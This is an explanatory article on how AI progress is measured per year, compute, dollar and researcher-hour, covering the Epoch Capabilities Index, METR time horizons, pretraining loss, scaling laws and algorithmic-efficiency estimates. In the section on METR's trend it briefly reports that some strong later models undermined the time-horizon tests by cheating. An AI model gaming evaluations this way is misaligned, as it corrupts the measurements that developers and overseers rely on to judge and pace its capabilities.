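# Measuring AI progress per year, per unit of compute, per dollar or per researcher-hour

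## What does it mean to measure AI progress per year, per unit of compute, per dollar or per researcher-hour?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is growth in what AI systems can do, such as answering exam questions, writing software or proving theorems. Researchers usually track it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. A score measures the level a system has reached. The rate of progress is the rise in the score divided by the increase in something else, and four units are in common use for the divisor: years, units of compute, dollars and researcher-hours.

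These four measures can show different trends over the same period. Suppose a company doubles its budget every year, and each year's model beats the last by the same number of points. Progress per year is steady, but progress per dollar halves annually because the same gain costs twice as much as it did the year before.

For a long time, the choice of unit mattered mainly to forecasters. In November 2026, Pachocki published internal measurements of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that developers should adopt a common metric to inform shared safety standards. Twelve days later, Kaplan released the equivalent curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and weighed the metric's drawbacks. Both men lead science at their companies, and both were thinking about pacing, which means deliberately slowing the arrival of more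 capable AI. Anyone who writes a limit on the pace of progress has to decide what to measure and whether to measure it per year, per unit of compute, per dollar or per researcher-hour.

### The four denominators

A rate of progress is a gain in capability (ΔC) divided by a change in an input (ΔX), or ΔC / ΔX. For time, X is measured in years. The other inputs tend to grow exponentially, so researchers usually count them in doublings or tenfold increases, giving ΔC / Δlog X. An extra million dollars of computing matters much more to a small project than to a large one, while a doubling is significant for both. But on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, a straight line looks like steady returns, even though each step along the axis takes several times as much of the input as the step before. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses charts of this kind, which OpenAI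 released with its o1 model, and warns that many people got excited because they misread them.

Time is the easiest denominator to measure because it requires only release dates. It is also the least informative about causes, because progress per year combines the effects of everything people spent and learned during that year.

Writers often conflate three kinds of compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model. Research compute is all the compute a developer uses while making models, including for failed experiments. Inference compute is the compute used to run a finished model. A developer can use more of any of the three to improve a model's score. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes particularly large gains in mathematics, software and science from letting models work through intermediate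 steps before they answer, which uses inference compute. Dividing those gains by training compute alone makes the training look more productive than it was.

Progress per dollar is also ambiguous, because the dollars can be the cost of one training run, a company's whole development budget, or the price of completing a task with a finished model.

Research labor is the hours of work that go into AI research. Headcount used to be a fair proxy for it, but it is a poorer one now that AI systems write much of the code and run experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* therefore proposes tracking how much of a company's AI research is done by AI and how the company allocates its compute. In principle, one can add human and AI labor together, but this requires estimating how many human hours the AI's work replaced, which is hard.

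Labor and research compute need to be counted separately because progress requires both researchers to devise experiments worth running and compute to run them. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45, with labor covering both people and AI. Under this formula, doubling labor alone speeds up progress by 46%, doubling research compute alone speeds it up by 37%, and doubling both doubles it.

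### Three measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) condenses many benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the method by fitting one equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b is how sharply that benchmark separates models, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models share some benchmarks, the fit can place a recent model tested only on hard benchmarks on the same scale as an old one tested only on easy benchmarks. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet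 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that using one number per model is a simplification. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark with images.

METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, developed the time horizon metric and describes it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours 17 minutes. An agent usually finishes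 such a task several times faster than a person would, so the figure reflects how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent can keep working.

Time-horizon estimates are imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons also vary by type of task, and are 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer-use tasks than on software tasks. Statistical choices have a smaller effect. METR (2026) estimated that capping task length at eight hours lowers the 50% horizon by 10 to 15%.

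Pretraining loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. To calculate the loss, researchers take text that the model has never seen, look up the probability it gave to each piece of text that came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A lower loss, also called log-perplexity, is better. Pachocki's post gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If those are natural logarithms, the typical probability for the correct next piece rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

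Loss figures depend on the test text and on how a developer splits text into tokens. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises this as an objection to using them to compare or regulate companies. OpenAI's test text, for instance, comes from its own codebase.

### Why "twice as fast" depends on the scale

David Rein, a co-author of the time-horizon paper, said in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the project began as an attempt to provide a y-axis, one measure that could track AI for longer than any single benchmark lasts. ECI has the same purpose. Both put old and new models on one chart, but their lines have different shapes.

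Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons and found that the formula horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is the capability score, fits the data fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. The best models' scores rose linearly by about 0.55 units a year, which the formula converts to a 7.6-fold increase in the horizon each year. Progress therefore looks steady on one chart and explosive on the other, even though both describe the models in nearly the same way.

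This makes phrases like "twice as fast" ambiguous. When ECI launched, Epoch AI noted that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If a developer's best model has a one-hour horizon, and the developer gains 5 ECI points this year and 10 next year, the horizon would grow at that rate from one hour to two, and then from two to eight. Progress in the second year would be twice as fast measured in ECI points but six times as fast measured in hours gained.

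ECI and time horizon differ on which gains in AI capability are larger, whereas Celsius and Fahrenheit always rank temperature differences in the same order, despite having different zeros and degree sizes. Some critics conclude that general capability has no good y-axis, and their case is strong when each measure is considered individually.

With ECI, the equal spacing comes from the logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the steps from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% both count as one unit of capability. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. But other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores about as well, and they would space the models differently. The method also assumes that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape. And people design new benchmarks to tell current models apart,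 so the benchmarks behind the scale change as the models do.

Time horizon looks sturdier because hours have a true zero, so an eight-hour task is twice as long as a four-hour one. But it is unclear how task length translates into ability. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its list about four months later, had one of 4 hours 49 minutes. If capability is proportional to hours, the gap between those two models is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and no ability at all, which few people would accept. A natural fix is to assume that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. Each doubling of the horizon is then an equal step in ability, and exponential growth in the horizon becomes linear growth in ability. The data do not establish which reading is right. Either way, the time-horizon author quoted above warns that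 doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation.

Loss has an exact definition and, as a measure of prediction, doesn't have these problems of interpretation, but it is hard to know what a fall of 0.05 will bring. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. ECI and time horizon are approximately the same quantity on two scales, but loss is a different quantity, and no formula can convert it into either of them. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which loss leaves out.

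Many comparisons remain valid even if the spacing of the capability scale is arbitrary. Rankings hold at least roughly, since a model that scores higher on most tests is probably more capable. Comparisons at a fixed level of capability also hold. "This method reaches last year's score with a third of the compute" requires only that two scores be equal, and equal scores stay equal when the scale is stretched. The same is true of "this company reached that level eight months after its rival". Both statements compare inputs or dates, which have well-defined units, and use the capability measure only to check for a match.

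A sudden break in a trend also survives any smooth stretching of the measure's axis. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, some seven times as fast. Stretching the axis multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. It can, however, create or remove a gradual acceleration. Even a sudden break is informative only if the measure has no kink of its own and tracks the thing one cares about. A composite test can have a kink where it switches from short, easy tasks to longer ones that separate models more sharply, which would make steady improvement look like a sudden acceleration. The second condition may not hold for log-perplexity, since ECI shows no break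 to match the one in OpenAI's loss data. To explain the gap, METR researchers hypothesise that models differ in how well they turn additional output into better results, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

### From dollars to effective compute

The denominators are connected, and two multiplications give most of the connection:

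training compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

The first line is simple bookkeeping. The second accounts for better training methods, which get the same result from fewer operations. If methods have become three times as efficient since some reference date, a training run today achieves what would have taken three times as many operations then. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gave an early estimate that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, because the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold and training had become 25 times as efficient.

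Both lines also determine the cost of repeating an old achievement. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) attributes falling training costs to more compute per dollar and better algorithms. Research labor does not appear in either line, but it contributes mostly through the second, because researchers find the better algorithms, using research compute to test their ideas.

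Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain component of effective compute because it can't be measured directly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, points out that effective compute is defined only relative to a chosen performance metric. The move from GPT-4o to o3 added a great deal of effective compute when measured by a capability index, but almost none when measured by pretraining loss. The gain from a new method can also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines this gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs C / f(C) compute to match the old method with compute C. If f rises with C, the same innovation yields a larger gain in a large run than in a small one, so part of what looks like faster invention may be old inventions used at a larger scale.

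### One year, worked through

The following numbers are illustrative. They are round figures for the sake of the arithmetic.

The time horizon of the best models doubles every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth per year. Over the same year, spending on the largest training run grows 2.5-fold, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, so training compute grows 2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5-fold. Algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3.5 × 3.5, or about 12-fold. The research staff grows 1.5-fold.

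We can turn this into rates by calculating how much the horizon grows while an input grows tenfold. That factor is 10 raised to the power (log of horizon growth ÷ log of input growth), using base-10 logs. The horizon grows 3.3-fold while spending grows 2.5-fold, so the exponent for spending is 0.52 ÷ 0.40 = 1.30. Since 10^1.30 is about 20, the horizon grows about 20-fold for each tenfold increase in spending.

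| Input | Growth in the year | Time to grow tenfold | Horizon growth per tenfold of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | ×12 | 11 months | about 3-fold |
| Training compute | ×3.5 | 22 months | about 9-fold |
| Spending | ×2.5 | 2.5 years | about 20-fold |
| Research staff | ×1.5 | 5.7 years | over 800-fold |

The last column follows entirely from the one before it. A staff that grows 1.5-fold a year takes 5.7 years to grow tenfold, and in that time a horizon that grows 3.3-fold a year multiplies by more than 800. This figure does not predict what would happen if a company hired ten times as many people tomorrow. The slower an input grows, the more productive it looks, and an input that did not grow at all would look infinitely productive. Each row also attributes the whole year's gain to a single input, although the others were growing too.

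Changing the definition of research labor can shift the result just as easily. Suppose AI systems took on so much of the work that total research labor, human and AI together, rose fivefold in the year. The horizon would then have grown about 5.5-fold per tenfold increase in research labor, compared with over 800-fold per tenfold increase in headcount.

The same sensitivity appears with measured inputs. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, training costs 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold a year since 2023. These figures are roughly consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. If they replace the round figures and the growth in horizon stays at 3.3-fold, the gain per tenfold of compute drops from 9-fold to about 5.5-fold. The gain per tenfold of spending drops from 20-fold to 9-fold, even though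 model performance is unchanged.

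## How steady has AI progress been from year to year?

AI progress is usually measured per year because release dates are public, while the compute, money and staff behind a model are mostly secret. Companies also can't manipulate calendar time to make their results look better, although they do choose when to release. Governments and employers plan in months and years, so they can use forecasts in those units directly. The method also worked well for several years, when researchers plotted capability against date, got a nearly straight line, and extended it.

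### METR's trend and the ceiling of its tasks

The best-known of these lines comes from METR's original time-horizon paper of March 2025. METR assembled 170 software and research tasks, which take a person anywhere from seconds to most of a working day, and tested models going back to 2019. The models' 50% time horizons doubled about every seven months, lying close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

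Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's latest fit has the horizon doubling every 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158 days. That is 7.1-fold growth per year, up from 3.3-fold on the old line. The interval corresponds to annual growth of 5-fold to 11-fold, so the tenfold figure that Metavert also quotes is possible but on the high side.

Individual measurements are much less certain than the slope. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, so a 129-day doubling time predicts about 6 hours by February 2026. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month. That is twice the prediction, but Understanding AI reports that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, which includes the predicted value. David Rein of METR warned at the time that the measurement was "extremely noisy."

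The noise comes from a shortage of hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones in the set. With few failures to fit, the curve's position at long task lengths is mostly guesswork. METR labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and its *February 2026 progress report* describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated. At the trend rate, a 12-hour horizon in early February would pass 16 hours before the end of March, so in the spring of 2026 the time horizon stopped being a good way to test whether its own trend was continuing. Metavert adds that some of the strongest later models undermined the tests by cheating. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, uses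 a composite METR Capability Index alongside the horizons.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how errors in the human completion times, which METR treats as exactly known, would affect the trend. Counting the failed human attempts raises the time horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time depends on the slope of the trend on a logarithmic chart, which stays the same when an error multiplies every horizon by the same factor. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, long tasks would look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data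 from METR.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty for an AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, difficulty barely rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed the easy stretch in roughly 2023 and 2024, so growth in time horizons probably overstated progress in those years. That growth sped up once models reached the harder stretch, even though the added difficulty should have slowed it.

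### The break in 2024

Epoch AI found a similar change in the ECI. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI extended its data back to December 2021 to make the comparison, and it advises caution with scores from before 2023. It also estimates that progress in METR's data accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

The two measures agree fairly well. At 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, a gain of 8 points a year means the horizon grows threefold annually, and 15 points means it grows eightfold. METR's old and new doubling times give annual growth of 3.3-fold and 7.1-fold. However, both measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

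Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a more careful test. Any flexible curve can fit past data, so the researchers judged eight curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. They fitted each curve to the early models, measured its error over the following six months, then added one more model and repeated. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

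On three of the four measures (ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks), two separate straight lines fit the data better than a single one. One line was for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and the other was for all other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single line fit best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems on which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that this is because companies had not been training their models for such conditions. However, there was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

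The jump may also explain why the ECI break comes five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, though the break supposedly reflects those models. A fitted line that can bend but not jump has to bend early to meet a sudden step. A later fit by Epoch AI separates reasoning models from other models and gives 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest.

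Progress has been steady since then. In Epoch AI's data, the record score rose from 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, and to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The rate was just under 15 points a year in both periods.

### Did Claude Mythos Preview leave the trend?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the company's earlier models on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. That version includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic fitted two lines to its scores, one before a break and one after. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6. The 67.4 figure is based on the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and one unusually good model can produce a very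 steep line over so short a period.

Anthropic drew a trend line through its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos, was 1.0 point above the line, which is within the margin of error.

One explanation is that Mythos was a larger model than the Opus series. A company that adds a bigger size gets a one-time gain, after which each size improves at its usual pace. The other explanation is that progress at Anthropic had sped up, perhaps because the company was using its models to help build their successors. Opus 4.7 fits the first explanation better, but it is only weak evidence against the second, because nine days is far too short for help from Mythos to show up in another finished model, even if the company had used Mythos internally somewhat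 earlier.

METR's later assessment of Anthropic, which also covered unreleased models, found a trend of about 29 points a year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew its graph in several ways and concluded that a jump alone does not fit, but that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. That is a real acceleration, though much smaller than a straight line through the jump would suggest.

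Another commentator, nostalgebraist, doubts that any of this was new. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, points out that the 2024 break in the industry's record reflected faster progress at OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not begin improving faster until late 2025, when their pace also increased by a factor of about two and they overtook OpenAI's. On this account, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and progress at the frontier was never four times as fast as before.

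Epoch AI's scores partly support this. The score of Anthropic's best model rose about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then until the release of Fable 5, a general-use model of the Mythos class. But the second rate is only 16 if the period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, which came out twelve days before Fable 5. So most of Anthropic's apparent acceleration on the public index comes from one new class of model. Fable 5 had little effect on the industry-wide trend, because it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point.

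### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The largest break so far is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham took the published losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 and fitted two straight segments that meet at a breakpoint:

loss(t) = a − b·t − c·max(0, t − t₀)

Here t₀ is the date of the break (February 2026 in the best fit), b is the yearly fall before it (0.022), and b + c is the yearly fall after it (0.156). The researchers left out an internal OpenAI model that appears on the chart. The later fall is about seven times the earlier one, but this ratio depends on the method used to fit the trend, and Techkoll reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten.

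The choice of slope makes a large difference even to a nine-month forecast. The old slope predicts a fall of 0.022 × 0.75, or about 0.02, while the new slope predicts 0.156 × 0.75, or about 0.12. The difference of 0.10 is larger than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which was about 0.08. At the old slope, a fall of 0.12 would take more than five years.

Several people have questioned whether the break is real. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of held-out text. The small sample affects the individual losses more than the trend. All the models predicted the same text, so if it is unusually hard, it is hard for all of them, and the differences between their losses stay largely the same. The sample is a bigger problem for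 generalizing, because the text is code from one company, and prediction of other kinds of text may have improved at a different pace.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to cut text into fewer, longer pieces, which are harder to predict and so raise the loss per piece. This could have hidden some of the improvement before the 2026 break, making the old slope too flat and the ratio of seven too high. It can't have caused the break itself, because the tokenizer changed in 2024.

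In a different objection, gw (2026) accepts the numbers but disputes what they mean for the future. *gw's Shortform* argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. As evidence, gw cites OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who said that Spud, a model from around March 2026, brought two years of research to fruition at the same time. The loss data fit this account. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little despite being almost three years apart, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

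If gw is right, neither slope is a good basis for forecasting the next few years, because the first reflects a stall and the second a recovery. The average over the whole period, roughly 0.04 to 0.05 a year, would be a better starting point. At that rate, the fall over nine months would be about 0.03, which is much closer to the forecast based on the old slope than to the one based on the new slope.

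Anthropic's loss curve, published by Kaplan, provides a partial check because Anthropic did not have the same stall. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and that part of the contrast may come from OpenAI's flat years. The two companies used different test texts, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The weaker acceleration at Anthropic supports gw's explanation for much of OpenAI's sevenfold figure. But a delay inside OpenAI would not make Anthropic's loss fall faster, so some of the acceleration probably has a more general cause.

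### Release dates and unreleased models

All of these charts depend on release dates, which reflect business decisions as well as technical achievements. A company may finish a model and then hold it back for months for further training, safety testing or commercial reasons. A constant delay moves the trend line to the right and leaves its slope correct, but a delay that grows or shrinks over time changes the slope.

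Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 15 points a year, and over two years the delay before release grows from two months to eight. The public then sees only 18 months of progress in 24 months. Outsiders measure 11.25 points a year and conclude that progress has slowed by a quarter, although the internal rate hasn't changed. If the delay later shrinks back to two months, progress will appear to speed up even if the internal rate stays the same.

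Short trends are especially sensitive to differences in how long a lab holds models before release. In the loss data, the steep segment covers about nine months. If OpenAI had held the first model in that segment two months longer than the last one, the same fall in loss would have taken eleven months, and the slope would be about 0.13 a year instead of 0.156. A two-month shift would hardly change the slope of the segment before the break, which covers several years.

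Which date to use is also sometimes unclear. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but limited access to it, and released Fable 5 for general use in June. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models includes Fable 5 but not Mythos Preview. At 14 points a year, two months of progress is about 2.3 points, more than the margin by which many models on that list set their records.

The gap between public and internal models is sometimes small. In METR's graph of Anthropic's models, dprkay found two unreleased models whose scores differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points from those of public models with the same dates. At 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. Outsiders rarely see such comparisons, though, and they can't tell from a date axis whether the gap is three weeks or six months.

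Progress can also seem faster when companies release small updates more often, because the public record then follows their internal progress more closely. To guard against this, Epoch AI also ran its tests on scores interpolated for every day between record-setting releases, and its main conclusions held.

### How far ahead a calendar trend can predict

Extrapolating the past trend works well as long as companies keep building models the same way. Projecting the ECI's rise between o1-mini and GPT-5 forward ten months would have predicted Fable 5's score to within a tenth of a point. Such a close match is partly luck, because a single score is uncertain by several points, but the method was clearly sound over that period.

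Extrapolating a trend fails when the trend breaks. GPT-4 Turbo held the ECI record in April 2024 with 127.6. Adding 8 points a year, the rate up to then, gives about 145 for June 2026. The actual record was 162.5, and models had already reached 145 in the spring of 2025, so the forecast would have been about 14 months behind after 26 months. Fitting the earlier data more carefully would not have helped, because the scores of ordinary models held no information about how well reasoning models would do.

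Experienced forecasters have made the same kind of error. On January 14, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made predictions about AI progress in 2026. Within weeks, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* on Planned Obsolescence.

The long-range forecast remains uncertain even when we know that the trend has broken. In Epoch AI's tests, several accelerating curves did about as well as the two straight lines on individual measures. Such curves can give similar forecasts for six months ahead but very different ones for three years ahead, so the data support short forecasts much better than long ones. The data also support forecasts about programming and mathematics better than those about work that is harder to grade automatically, where reinforcement learning may have helped less.

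A calendar trend combines the effects of all the inputs, so it is least useful for predicting what would happen if one of them changed. The slope of 14 or 15 ECI points a year doesn't show how much slower progress would be if spending stopped growing, or how much faster it would be if AI took over most of the research. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's loss chart as rare transparency from a closed company, but asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That plot would show how much of the fall in loss since February 2026 came from larger training runs and how much from better use of the same compute.

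## How much capability does a given amount of compute buy?

On a chart like the one Raschka asked for, with training compute on the horizontal axis, a developer moves along a curve by doing a bigger training run and to a new curve by using a better method. If the method stays fixed, pretraining loss falls very regularly as compute increases.

### Scaling laws

Researchers find the curve by training models of different sizes with the same method and the same kind of data. The loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, in a pattern that researchers call a scaling law:

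L(C) = E + a × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to the results. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the run is, because text is never fully predictable. Kaplan and colleagues published laws of this type in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues revised them in 2022.

The exponent α sets how quickly returns diminish. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.) reports an exponent of 0.093 for small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. At that value, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss, L − E, by 10^(−0.093), or about 0.81, and halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times the compute. Hoffmann's exponent, measured with different text and a different tokenizer, was 0.154. At that value, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

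The law holds only while the method stays the same. If a better method makes each operation f times as effective, the loss becomes E + a × (f × C)^(−α). If compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis, this moves the whole curve left by log f.

Capability indexes also rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a slope of about 6.5 ECI points per unit of natural log of compute across models in Epoch AI's data. That is 4.5 points per doubling of compute and 15 points per tenfold increase, and 15 points is about a year of progress at the recent rate.

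Compute doesn't account for all 15 points, because models with more compute also tend to be newer and use better methods. Ho and colleagues found that the slope on their capability scale was 0.22 across all models, but averaged only 0.168 within families of models that share a recipe. A correction of that size would reduce the 15 points to about 11.

### Two ways to measure a better method

Ho and colleagues describe each model with a simple equation, in which q stands for the quality of the method and k for the amount of capability that compute buys:

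capability = k × ln(training compute) + q

If q rises by Δq in a year, a developer who keeps compute fixed gains Δq units of capability, while one who only wants to match last year's capability needs e^(Δq/k) times less compute. On a chart of capability against log compute with one line for each year, these gains are the vertical and horizontal distances between the lines.

For frontier models, Ho and colleagues estimate that capability rises by 0.297 units a year (Δq) with compute fixed. With k at 0.168, this means the compute needed for a given capability falls about 6-fold a year. Δq is a little over half of the frontier's total rise of 0.55 units a year. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to training runs that grow about 4.5-fold a year.

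The horizontal measure, the compute saving, is much more fragile because it depends exponentially on 1/k. Ho and colleagues had only three usable model families, all from Meta. The LLaMA 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a 4-fold annual saving, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give a k of 0.12 and a 20-fold saving. The corresponding capability gains at fixed compute differ far less, at 0.26 and 0.40 units. Researchers still usually quote the compute saving, partly because compute has a natural unit, FLOP, and capability does not.

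Compute savings also leave out much of the progress that comes from new capabilities. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. That comparison was possible because AlexNet existed in 2012. For a capability that the methods of 2012 could have reached only with an impractical amount of compute, the calculated saving would be enormous but would mean little. According to the paper, the 44-fold figure may therefore strongly understate progress in the period.

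### Estimates of algorithmic progress

For several years the standard figure was 3-fold a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper that Anson Ho also led. The figure covered pretraining between 2012 and 2023, and a later recalculation gave a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The estimate relied on the assumption that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, now at METR, argued that this assumption could have inflated the growth rate as much as ninefold, and Ho has called the objection potentially devastating.

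Ho and colleagues prefer the 6-fold figure from 2025, which has a range of 1-fold to 50-fold across the three families. They also estimated the rate more directly by sorting models into narrow bands of capability, picking out those that needed less compute than any earlier model in the band, and fitting a line to the falling requirement. Ten bands gave rates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold.

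The direct approach is very sensitive to individual releases, even though it sounds more trustworthy than a statistical model. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that gap were a monthly trend, the training compute needed for a given level of performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, each year. Ho and colleagues consider the method less reliable and use it mainly as a check.

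Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, defends the direct approach for the narrower question of catch-up progress, which is how quickly later developers can reduce the compute needed to match an existing capability. Using models from 2023 to 2025 and an average of ten benchmarks, Scher found a median rate of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold. As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the compute, a rate of about 40-fold a year.

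Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the 2025 paper with Ho, first objected that the result came from two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Shah withdrew the objection after Scher removed both models and still got estimates of 16-fold and 44-fold. Shah's other two objections are stronger. Developers of newer models are more likely to have optimized for the benchmarks, and part of reasoning models' scores comes from inference compute, which a training figure omits. Shah still agrees that 3-fold is too low for catch-up. Scher predicted that the compute needed for one particular score would fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, and Shah predicted about 13-fold.

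Followers can catch up faster than the frontier advances for reasons mostly unrelated to better algorithms. A follower can train on the leading model's outputs and already knows that the goal is achievable. So a 20-fold catch-up rate does not mean that the leading developer's methods became 20 times as efficient.

| Source | What it covers | Annual fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
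| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Frontier models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
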